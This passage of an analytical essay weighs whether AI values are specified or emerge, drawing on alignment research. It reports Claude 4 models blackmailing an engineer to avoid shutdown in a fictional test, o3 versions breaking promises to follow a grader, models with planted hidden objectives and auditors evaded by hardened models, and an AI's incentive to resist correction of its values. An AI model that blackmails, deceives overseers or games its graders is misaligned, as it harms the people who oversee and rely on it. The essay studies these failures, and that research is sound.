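In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would wipe out humanity. Part of their argument is that modern AI is "grown, not crafted". Engineers don't write a language model's weights, the numbers that are set during training, and they usually can't explain what a particular weight does. When a model cheats on a task, nobody can find a faulty line of code that explains the cheating.

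Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a language model has no part-by-part design, but the comparison with a growing organism goes only so far. An embryo's cells respond to local signals. A model's weights come from a central training procedure, which changes all of them together to reduce a loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ).

Here θ is the full list of weights, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Training updates every weight using the gradient of the overall loss, rather than a local rule based on neighbouring weights.

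Training a language model more closely resembles training the lizard automaton's rule, which was just as centralized. The lizard then grew from a seed by following the finished rule, and only that growth was local. A language model has no such stage of local growth. Its weights normally stay fixed while it writes an answer, and each new word can depend on all of the text before it.

A central procedure should also make the specification easier to look for, because a company can keep every training text and every score. Nobody kept such a record of what selected a frog's ancestors.

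### Where people fix the outcome

Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture on how companies train models, describes a first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of web text. It receives the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The loss is

L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token that actually comes next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

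The formula has no term for truth or kindness, so the standard comes from the training text as a whole. As with Sakour's handwritten sevens, the best prediction is a compromise among all the continuations of similar beginnings in that text. If most stories about an AI facing shutdown end with the AI turning on its makers, a good predictor will continue such a story that way.

Companies also write down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic's constitution explains how its Claude models should act and why, and OpenAI has its Model Spec. These documents are the closest thing to a bridge builder's list of requirements. But unlike with the stored image of the lizard, no simple formula measures how far an answer is from these documents, so people have to turn them into example texts for the model to imitate, or into instructions for whatever scores its answers.

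Scoring matters most in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The procedure tries to increase

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ],

the average score R over tasks x and the model's answers y. The score comes from a grader, which may be a set of software tests, another language model, or a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between answers. Lambert puts the number of environments in this stage at about a million, and estimates that RL now takes more computing than the first stage. Each environment needs a way of scoring, so the problem Krcah had with one formula for jumping can occur in any of them.

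Finally, developers choose which model to release. This choice can act as a selection regime without a written score, as when a researcher runs twenty simulations and keeps the one she likes. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models a similar process for training recipes, as a population in which fitter recipes leave more copies. Any trait that tends to accompany fitness becomes more common. The paper's result about what the models learn depends on the strong assumption that a single number captures everything relevant about a recipe.

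These sources of specification can conflict. To find out which of them a model's behaviour follows, someone has to change one and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Training on reasons

In a fictional test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than some part of training that had rewarded such behaviour by mistake. The safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the test the model acted on its own with software tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from the corpus in this unfamiliar setting and continued the scenario as a dramatic story. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

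The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test. Every example showed the right action, yet the rate of misbehaviour, averaged over blackmail and two similar tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples using extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. The new examples still showed the right action but included more of the reasons for it, and the rate fell to about 3%.

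Training on 3 million tokens of quite different examples, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, also brought the rate down to about 1%. Reaching that rate with examples resembling the test had taken 85 million tokens. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

That last comparison is close to the strict test of relocation, since most of the method stayed the same and the behaviour changed with how the constitution entered the examples. It doesn't fully isolate the constitution's effect, because a second draft may be better in other ways too. Rewriting each answer without the constitution in view would show how much the document contributed.

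Kutasov and colleagues also generated documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, and trained a model on them in the way models are trained before they learn to chat. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail and the constitution does not directly mention these tests. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had learned more than how to recite it. But even the later Claude Opus 4.5 answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently.

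The improvement lasted through later RL training, but the researchers used environments aimed at harmlessness, so the graders rewarded the same kind of behavior that the documents encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit graders that reward it for doing so, and they say that developers still need a way to keep rewards consistent with the constitution.

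They had run into a small case of that problem. When they used the reward model from Claude's training to pick good examples, the results were worse than when they used a language model instructed to check whether the AI had given in to temptation. They suspect that the reward model, which was produced by the same company as the constitution, was a poor judge of proper behaviour in such situations.

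### When the grader and the developer disagree

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model's behaviour doesn't show whether it is following the grader or the developers' intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader internally and its behaviour depends on what that grader supposedly rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

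A capable model may recognise a note like that as a test. The researchers therefore trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts about what various parties prefer. For one copy of a model, the documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. For a second copy, they described the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, explains that the documents had to cover both the grader and the users because a model that learned only about the grader might write double quotation marks after inferring that users like them too.

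If R is the share of answers with double quotation marks, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader double, users single) − logit R(grader single, users double),

where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A model that ignores both parties scores about 0, one that sides with the grader scores above 0, and one that sides with users scores below.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of an RL run that included no safety training. They tested three harmless coding-style choices and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Later versions sided more strongly with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. Results for pairings without the grader changed much less, so RL had not simply made the model more responsive to any party it had learned about.

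The next experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, and the last column gives Δ, calculated from these rates.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Δ |
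|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version followed the grader in both columns, whichever side the leadership was on. It already broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed after training on the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke fewer promises after training on either set, perhaps because both sets discussed honesty at length.

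To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please one party each. In most tests the measure correctly identified the party. But on three of the four coding tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. Even so, a small gap in the grader's favour should be treated as weak evidence.

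The gap for the late o3 is not small, but it may not be typical. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. So RL does not always make a model reward-seeking to a degree that this method detects. The o3 results also come from versions that had no safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave.

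### Which traits spread

A grader scores a model's answers, but different internal strategies can produce the same answer. A model can keep a promise because it has learned to keep promises, or because it has learned to do whatever the grader checks for. As long as the grader checks for honesty, the two strategies score equally well.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make one trait spread and another die out. They test it on several models and kinds of RL. *Physics of RL* offers a hypothesis about one such pressure, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough.

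A simplified calculation shows why variety might matter. Suppose that each round of practice multiplies the odds of using a strategy by the ratio of the average score with it, R₁, to the average score without it, R₀:

odds after n rounds = odds before × (R₁ / R₀)^n.

Suppose a trick doubles the score in one environment and has no effect elsewhere, while a habit of working out what the grader checks raises the score by 10% in every environment. Both start at odds of 1 to 1,000, and each round multiplies their odds by the same factor as the score. After 100 rounds in the trick's environment, its odds have grown by a factor of 2^100, far more than the habit's. If the 100 rounds are instead spread over 100 environments, the trick helps in only one round, and its odds reach 1 to 500. The habit helps in every round, so its odds grow by a factor of 1.1^100, or about 13,800, to roughly 14 to 1.

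If the hypothesis is right, it is awkward for developers, because Kutasov and colleagues recommend varied training. They found that behaviour improved faster when they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the safety environments. This finding is compatible with the hypothesis, because varied training favours whatever strategy works in every environment. If the graders reward good conduct in all of them, that strategy could be either good conduct or reward-seeking.

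Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a strategy gains an advantage from already being common. What a model learned from the corpus can therefore also affect which strategies the graders end up reinforcing.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) makes a related point with an equation like one that biologists use for selection in animals and plants:

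Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here Δz̄ is the change in average traits, β is the strength of selection on each trait, and G describes how the traits vary together. A breeder who selects for large hens may also get larger eggs without selecting for them. In RL, the model's initial weights play the role of G because they make some changes in behaviour much easier than others. As a result, a behaviour can initially become more common even if the answers that show it tend to score lower. The paper uses this to explain why RL often makes a model's answers longer. So someone with a perfect copy of the grader might still predict the wrong outcome.

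*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) removed the outside standard almost entirely. A small model answered questions, mostly about itself, then rated each answer from 0 to 9 without stated criteria, and this rating was its reward. Zhong ran this 60 times with the same starting model and the same questions in the same order, but the resulting models differed. Some claimed to have feelings, one wrote hyphenated nonsense, and another praised its own answers as worth full marks. Zhong calls it a toy project and left most of the design choices untested. Its limited evidence gives the dissolution view little support, because it shows many unspecified outcomes but nothing that makes them suitable.

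### Searching for a planted goal

Neither the documents nor the graders settle what a model has learned, so it would help to read the goal from the model itself. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether people could do this. Researchers trained a model to do anything it had learned would score highly with reward models, even if users would not want it, such as adding chocolate to unsuitable recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed.

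Companies now use language models as auditors too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and find behaviours the researchers had planted in those models' instructions. It performed about as well as the larger Claude Opus 4.6, scoring 72.7 for audit quality against 68.0, and rarely raised false alarms.

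To train an auditor, Rosu and Wang had to specify good auditing. In their first two attempts, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model. They also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms.

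Finding a planted behaviour is easier when nobody has tried to hide it. Rosu and Wang cite AuditBench, a 2026 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which the auditing systems that companies use largely failed on models hardened against them. Planted goals may also be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave unusually clear traces. Researchers can check an audit for a planted goal because they know what was planted, but when an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, they have no such record to show whether it missed something.

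Reward-seeking makes this worse, since a model that does whatever a grader rewards will also do well on a test that it recognises as one. Measuring a model's internal activity can help. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader inside another model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward during training fell. This shows that the representation influenced the model's behaviour and was not merely correlated with it, but it does not show everything the model would do if no grader were present.

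### Written and effective specifications

A model can also pick up a behaviour from training data that appears not to contain it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied versions of Google's Gemini trained to imitate a teacher model's answers. These versions were confused about the date and sometimes committed blackmail in the same contrived test that Claude 4 had failed. Filtering out bad examples often had surprisingly little effect. For some small sets of prompts, the behaviours remained when the prompts were deleted but disappeared when the prompts were kept and a different teacher answered them. The choice of teacher was therefore part of the effective specification, although nobody had chosen the teacher for its tendency to blackmail and nobody could see that tendency by reading the filtered answers.

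Good traits can spread beyond their training examples too. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into a larger RL run. The model improved on dozens of tests in areas the training had not covered, and it became harder to steer towards harm. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker ones on others. They suspect their data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

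Other alignment training carries over less well. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after Anthropic trained it on situations resembling the blackmail test. In situations very different from those, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods.

A written specification can therefore differ from the effective one. The clearest evidence is the broken promises of the late o3, which followed the grader even though the documents described a leadership that demanded honesty. The advice and stories in *Teaching Claude Why* are the best evidence that written principles can shape a model, since they changed behaviour in situations that nobody had written about. But the two studies tested different things. As far as Kutasov and colleagues could tell, nothing in Claude's training had rewarded blackmail,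 so the constitution only had to outweigh the influence of old stories. The o3 experiment put a stated wish in direct conflict with a grader, in a model with no safety training. A more direct test would train a model thoroughly on its constitution, then give it a long run of RL with graders that reward breaking it, and measure how much of the constitution's effect is left.

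## Do values formed through interaction escape specification?

Even when a constitution states values in words, a grader can reward something else. Some researchers propose not writing the values down at all, and instead raising an AI roughly as one raises a child, so that it forms its values by interacting with people or other AIs. If good values developed this way, and nobody had specified them by another route, this would be the best evidence yet for the dissolution view.

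### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2025), in *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment*, argues that anyone who tries to write down a complete set of human values faces three problems at once. David Hume pointed out that how people behave doesn't imply how they ought to behave, so even a perfect record of human choices would not show what an AI should do. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality conflict and have no common scale, but a reward function has to put them on one because it gives every outcome a single number. The third problem is that the world changes, partly because of AI, so values that fit today's circumstances may fit later ones badly. Spizzirri calls the combination the "specification trap".

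Legislators face the same three problems when they write a privacy law, but they amend the law when it goes wrong. The trap is therefore most serious for a specification that nobody can amend. Spizzirri's argument has moved towards this position over successive versions.

The first version recommended specifying a process of development instead of the values themselves. Agents would learn to predict one another and, in doing so, come to cooperate. Spizzirri calls this "syntropy" and measures it by the fall over time of

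ε(t) = H(A₂ | M₁),

the uncertainty that remains about what agent 2 will do once we know agent 1's model of it. If agent 2 turns left or right equally often and agent 1 can't tell which is coming, ε is 1 bit. If agent 1 learns to predict the turn correctly nine times in ten, ε falls to about 0.47 bits.

A burglar who learns when a family goes out has also reduced this uncertainty, and Spizzirri acknowledges that an agent might model people well in order to manipulate them. Two agents that never move also predict each other perfectly, a weakness similar to the trouble Sudhakaran and colleagues had with empty space. As with any criterion, somebody has to choose syntropy and check what it rewards. Spizzirri comes close to the relocation view in writing that the proposal "relocates the 'hard' choices" to the design of the developmental process, where people can at least test them.

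A second version made the stronger claim that specifying the content of values could never produce alignment that lasts as systems become more capable, and that the field had to move "from value specification to value emergence". But it also conceded that someone still has to specify the architecture, the training environment and the standard of success.

In the April 2026 version, Spizzirri resolves the awkwardness by narrowing his objection. He now accepts that every working system depends on specifications and objects only to those that are closed to revision. He argues that each of the three problems has a partial remedy, but that in a closed specification the remedies undermine one another. For example, a designer can settle the conflict between liberty and equality by giving each a fixed weight, but the weights go out of date, and updating them from new data about people's choices brings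 back Hume's problem. This argument is better than the earlier ones, which nearly ruled out Spizzirri's own proposal.

### Four kinds of closure

Spizzirri distinguishes four ways a system can be closed. Under parameter closure, its weights stop changing after training. Under objective closure, the score it was trained to maximise doesn't change in response to what the system does. Under oversight closure, people stop correcting it, or do so only as a formality. Under conceptual closure, it can't revise the categories through which it interprets values. For instance, a system might have learned what "consent" means before anyone had to ask whether consent counts when an AI has skilfully persuaded someone to give it.

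On this definition, a system is closed if its objective and concepts are both fixed, even if its weights keep changing. A spam filter that retrains every night is closed because it optimizes the same score using the same two categories. Retraining it more often would not make it open, because an open specification, in Spizzirri's phrase, has no "between updates".

That last requirement seems too strict. A country's law also stays fixed between amendments and court rulings, and few people would say this cuts it off from moral debate. Spizzirri offers no evidence that continuous revision works better than frequent revision. His claim that current alignment methods have all four kinds of closure is also exaggerated in at least one respect. Anthropic changed how it trained later models after Claude 4's blackmail, which was a slow but real correction by people.

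The definition does make the theory testable. Spizzirri accepts that a closed system that stayed aligned while becoming more capable and more independent would refute it. He also limits the claim to autonomous systems. He thinks a correct specification with monitoring and containment is enough for a tool.

An open system's values could drift, or somebody could manipulate them. Spizzirri answers that people can watch the values as they develop. Psychologists, for example, can often tell when a child's moral development has stalled, and can step in. The altered flatworms are less encouraging, since even a close observer would have missed the change in most of them.

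Monitoring also requires a standard for telling healthy development from drift. Spizzirri admits that "the monitoring regime itself is a specification that could close". If the monitors use a fixed list of warning signs, the list limits what the system may come to value and will go out of date, just as a list of values would. If they revise the list as the system develops, the system may influence the revisions. Spizzirri calls this the deepest question the argument raises and concedes that open specification may be incoherent if the problem has no solution. He also grants that the strongest objection to his theory is that "open specification" names a solution nobody has yet produced.

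### Organic alignment

*Align to flourish* is the mission statement of Softmax, a research lab co-founded by Emmett Shear, who briefly led OpenAI. It sets out an approach called organic alignment, in which individuals who depend on one another come to share a larger goal, the flourishing of their group. Its main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but, on Softmax's account, share the goal of the organism's flourishing.

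Softmax planned to train agents in simple game worlds until they could align with one another in small groups. Each successful group would then count as a single larger agent and learn to align with other groups, and this would repeat at larger scales until the agents could align with people. Softmax contrasts this with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. It argues that hierarchical alignment works until the person or the rules are wrong, and that the smarter the AI is, the more often it will be the one that is right.

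The worry about bad rules is reasonable, and the example of grader-following o3 shows what a capable system can do with a bad reward. But the comparison with cells leaves out the role of selection. Because a body's cells share a genome, a skin cell that dies for the body still helps copies of its own genes. Bodies whose cells cooperated badly also left fewer descendants. Softmax itself credits evolution with finding this form of alignment, so its best example is a product of selection, and a simulation has to replace that selection with something else.

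### What Softmax fixed and what its agents learned

Softmax published much of its software, so we can look for the replacement. Metta AI, the project's public description of its training code, sets out a grid world where agents see only the squares near them. They gather diamonds, turn them into energy at a charging station and spend it at a "heart altar" to earn rewards. They can also freeze other agents and steal from them, or put up shields.

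The programmers set the reward for hearts. Metta AI's *MettaGrid Environment* quotes the line of code that adds 1 to an agent's reward whenever it uses the altar. In the settings described there, making a heart takes three batteries, and agents also get smaller rewards of 0.005 for a unit of ore and 0.01 for a battery. These presumably serve the same purpose as Avida's rewards for simple operations. If the programmers had given the reward of 1 for using the charging station instead, the agents would presumably have learned to gather there.

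Concern for others entered through the reward too. The project's stated hypothesis is that social bonds, something like love in animals, are crucial to cooperative AI, and it models them by letting agents share rewards as relatives would. In one scheme the program draws a kinship score at random for every pair of agents. In another, the agents belong to teams whose members are all related to one another. The simplest form of such sharing would be

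R_i = r_i + Σ_j k_ij r_j,

where r_i is what agent i earns itself, k_ij is its kinship with agent j, and R_i is the total that training tries to increase. Suppose an agent can give up one heart so that a relative makes three. With a kinship of 0.5 its total changes by −1 + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5, so training favours the sacrifice. With a kinship of 0.2 the change is −0.4, and training discourages it. Agents trained this way might well become generous to their relatives, but the designer would have set how generous they should be.

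The public code also did not yet implement the whole idea. *MettaGrid Environment* lists sharing as a key feature of the world, but the programmers had not yet implemented the action for giving resources to another agent. Mate selection, in which agents would give something up to share their future rewards with a partner, was only a plan. It would have left more to the agents by letting them choose whom to care about, but the designers would still have set how much they had to give up.

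Softmax then built a set of games to measure how well agents work together. Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes the first game, in which a team of agents called Cogs makes and protects hearts on an asteroid. The agents can communicate only by moving and displaying symbols, and the team shares one score. An early release of *CoGames*, Softmax's software for these games, rewarded agents only when they made a heart. An optional variant added bonuses for collecting hearts and a varied stock of materials.

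Hearts were originally the goal of Softmax's *CoGames*. In a later release, agents earn a reward at every step in proportion to the territory they control, and a team has to use up a heart to capture a new position. Someone at Softmax made this change of values by editing the rules, and the agents had no part in it. The later game also has four roles, including a miner and a scout, with abilities that the designers wrote. An agent becomes a miner by picking up equipment at a station, whereas a cell in an embryo becomes a liver cell through its own development.

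The agents have to learn to find resources, decide which role the team lacks, predict what teammates will do from very little information and settle on what a displayed symbol means. No designer specifies that a heart symbol means "come and help". The agents develop such conventions by interacting, which is some evidence for the dissolution view. But the conventions are good or bad depending on whether they raise the team's score.

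To rank agents, Softmax mixes them into different teams and calculates

value over replacement = average score with the agent − average score without it.

If teams average 40 points without an agent and 46 with it, the agent scores 6. This score measures how much the agent helps its team, regardless of why it helps. Softmax also supplied a template for agents that follow a hand-written script, and an agent with a good script could score highly without having learned to care about anything. The lab acknowledges that its first games use fixed goals and says that later games will let agents develop shared goals and eventually shared values. So far, its published worlds test cooperation towards a goal that people chose.

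Softmax has since changed direction. In a May 2026 notice, *cogames* (2026), it announced that it was retiring the software in favour of a platform called Coworld. The company now describes itself as a universe of multiplayer games in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate, though it still names organic alignment as its mission. Anyone can publish a game on Coworld, with "graders to score the action". The asteroid game continues there, and Softmax's *Play Cogs vs Clips Daily* explains how to enter it.

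Many of the players are now language models that already have values from a company's training, but the rules of each game still define winning. In one game listed in Softmax's *Division standings*, three to six models negotiate and then bid for a single heart each turn, and the model with the most hearts at the end wins. In Softmax's version of the card game Hanabi, four models share one score, the sum of the stacks of cards they build together. A model that bargains hard in the first game and helps in the second is following the scoring in both.

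In a stricter test of organic alignment, researchers would train agents that depend on one another but are rewarded only for their individual results. The researchers would then end the dependence and see whether the agents still made sacrifices for the group. If these agents did, and agents that had never depended on others did not, the interaction would have produced a concern for the group that was not in the reward formula.

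### Inborn drives

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, offers an explanation of why designers keep having to supply a reward. He estimates that about 96% of the human brain, by volume, learns from scratch during a person's life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is largely determined by genes. It makes pain bad, sweetness good and loneliness unpleasant, and so supplies the rewards from which the larger part learns. Programmers building an AI that learns like a brain would have to write a substitute for this smaller part.

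A standard rule from reinforcement learning makes the argument concrete. A learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how good each situation s is, and after every step it makes the correction

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ],

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the next situation, α is the speed of learning and γ determines how much the future counts. Suppose a parent smiles every time a child shares a toy, a smile is worth 1 to the child, α is 0.1 and nothing else of value follows. The child's estimate of sharing rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19, and eventually approaches 1. For a child to whom smiles are worth nothing, r is always 0 and the estimate is still 0 after a thousand smiles.

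Byrnes answers people who suggest raising an AI in a loving family by arguing that such an upbringing works on children because they are born with drives that make affection and approval matter to them. A learner with other drives would develop different values in the same home. Byrnes compares a brain-like AI without social drives to a highly capable sociopath, who understands what other people feel but isn't moved by it.

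In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg tried something close to the experiment this suggests. They took an infant chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and for nine months treated her as they treated their baby son, Donald. Gua learned to use a spoon and obey spoken requests, but she did not become a human child. The case fits Byrnes's argument without proving it, since a chimpanzee differs from a child in far more than its drives. A clean test would change the drives while keeping the learner and the upbringing the same. That is hard with children but easy in a simulation, where it might mean changing one kinship score.

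The first version of Spizzirri's paper described an experiment in which "infant" agents in Minecraft would learn from teacher agents that could already use language. The infants would start without language or values but with hunger, pain, curiosity and loneliness. On Byrnes's account, their values would come from these four drives, and a designer who left out loneliness would be making a moral choice about what the agents could become. Spizzirri planned to check whether different experiences led to different values. The experiment could also give the same experiences to agents with different drives, which would show how much the designer had settled in advance.

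### What culture and imitation add

Upbringing matters more than Byrnes's argument can make it sound. People everywhere have much the same inborn drives, so those drives can't explain why societies have disagreed about slavery, duelling and whom a person may marry.

Children also copy a great deal that nobody rewards. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a treat out of a box, with some useless steps included. When the box was transparent and the steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children kept copying them. A species that learns like this can pass on customs whose purpose no individual understands.

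Language models are a stronger counterexample. They have never been hungry or lonely, but they pick up human moral attitudes from text, and training on documents about a constitution made Claude models less likely to resort to blackmail. A machine can evidently acquire values from people without having a copy of human drives.

Byrnes has replied that people don't learn from each other the way language models learn from text. Training on text turns what a model observes directly into what it does, whereas someone who watches a neighbour pray or steal copies the neighbour only if some part of them wants to. Byrnes thinks much of this copying comes from an inborn desire for the approval of people we admire, so culture itself depends on a drive. His argument then applies to AI that learns like a brain, but mostly not to today's language models.

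Imitation also needs something to imitate, such as a language model's training text. A child's standard comes from parents, friends and strangers, who correct the child and often disagree with one another. Unlike a reward for hearts, no single person wrote this standard, but it still comes from outside the child. If Levin is right that some goals come from neither design nor selection, a careful upbringing would not reliably control those goals either.

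### A rule for revising the rules

An AI that revises its values must follow some rule for revising them. If that rule never changes, it looks like a closed specification of how the values change. If the rule can change, a further rule determines how, and the same question arises about that further rule. A computer program can't contain an endless series of such rules, so it must have at least one that it does not revise.

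Despite this regress, values can come from interaction in the sense that experience can supply nearly all their detail while R stays short and fixed. This is possible because, by the information bound that applied to the lizard, the description of the final values can be about as long as the descriptions of R, the starting values and the AI's experiences combined. R determines which experiences count and what the AI does with them.

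Defenders of open specification can also say that R doesn't have to be right about values at the start, as long as it permits correction. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban by another in 1933. The amendment procedure included no position on alcohol, and people could use it both to make the mistake and to undo it.

A small calculation shows how far this reply goes. Let v be the AI's current value for something, h the value that people's feedback points to, and a the share of the gap that it closes in each round:

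v_new = v + a(h − v).

With a = 0.1, each round closes a tenth of the gap, so after 50 rounds only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, remains. An AI that starts 100 units away ends up about half a unit away, so a bad start hardly matters. But if the feedback itself is wrong by 5 units, the AI settles 5 units from the right answer, wherever it began. And if a drops to zero after ten rounds, about 35 of the 100 units of error remain permanently.

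So the designers can be wrong about the values, but they have to be right about whose feedback counts and keep a above zero. Keeping a above zero is difficult because an AI that acts on its present values has a reason to protect them, since a future version with different values would serve the present ones less well. The rule that permits correction therefore has to hold even when the AI's present values favor removing it. It also has to distinguish correction from manipulation, which the digit automaton could not do.

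The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building AI that is uncertain about what people want, so that it treats correction as useful information. Spizzirri objects that such a system still has a closed objective, because it optimises against a fixed model of human preferences. But a commitment to accept correction may be one of the few things that should be closed. Germany's constitution can be amended in most respects, but it forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, because its drafters had seen the Nazis use the Weimar Republic's legal procedures to dismantle democracy.

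Correction also takes time. Americans could live with Prohibition for thirteen years while they changed their minds, but an AI that starts 100 units away is still about 35 units away after ten rounds. The reply works only if nothing the AI does in those rounds is irreversible.
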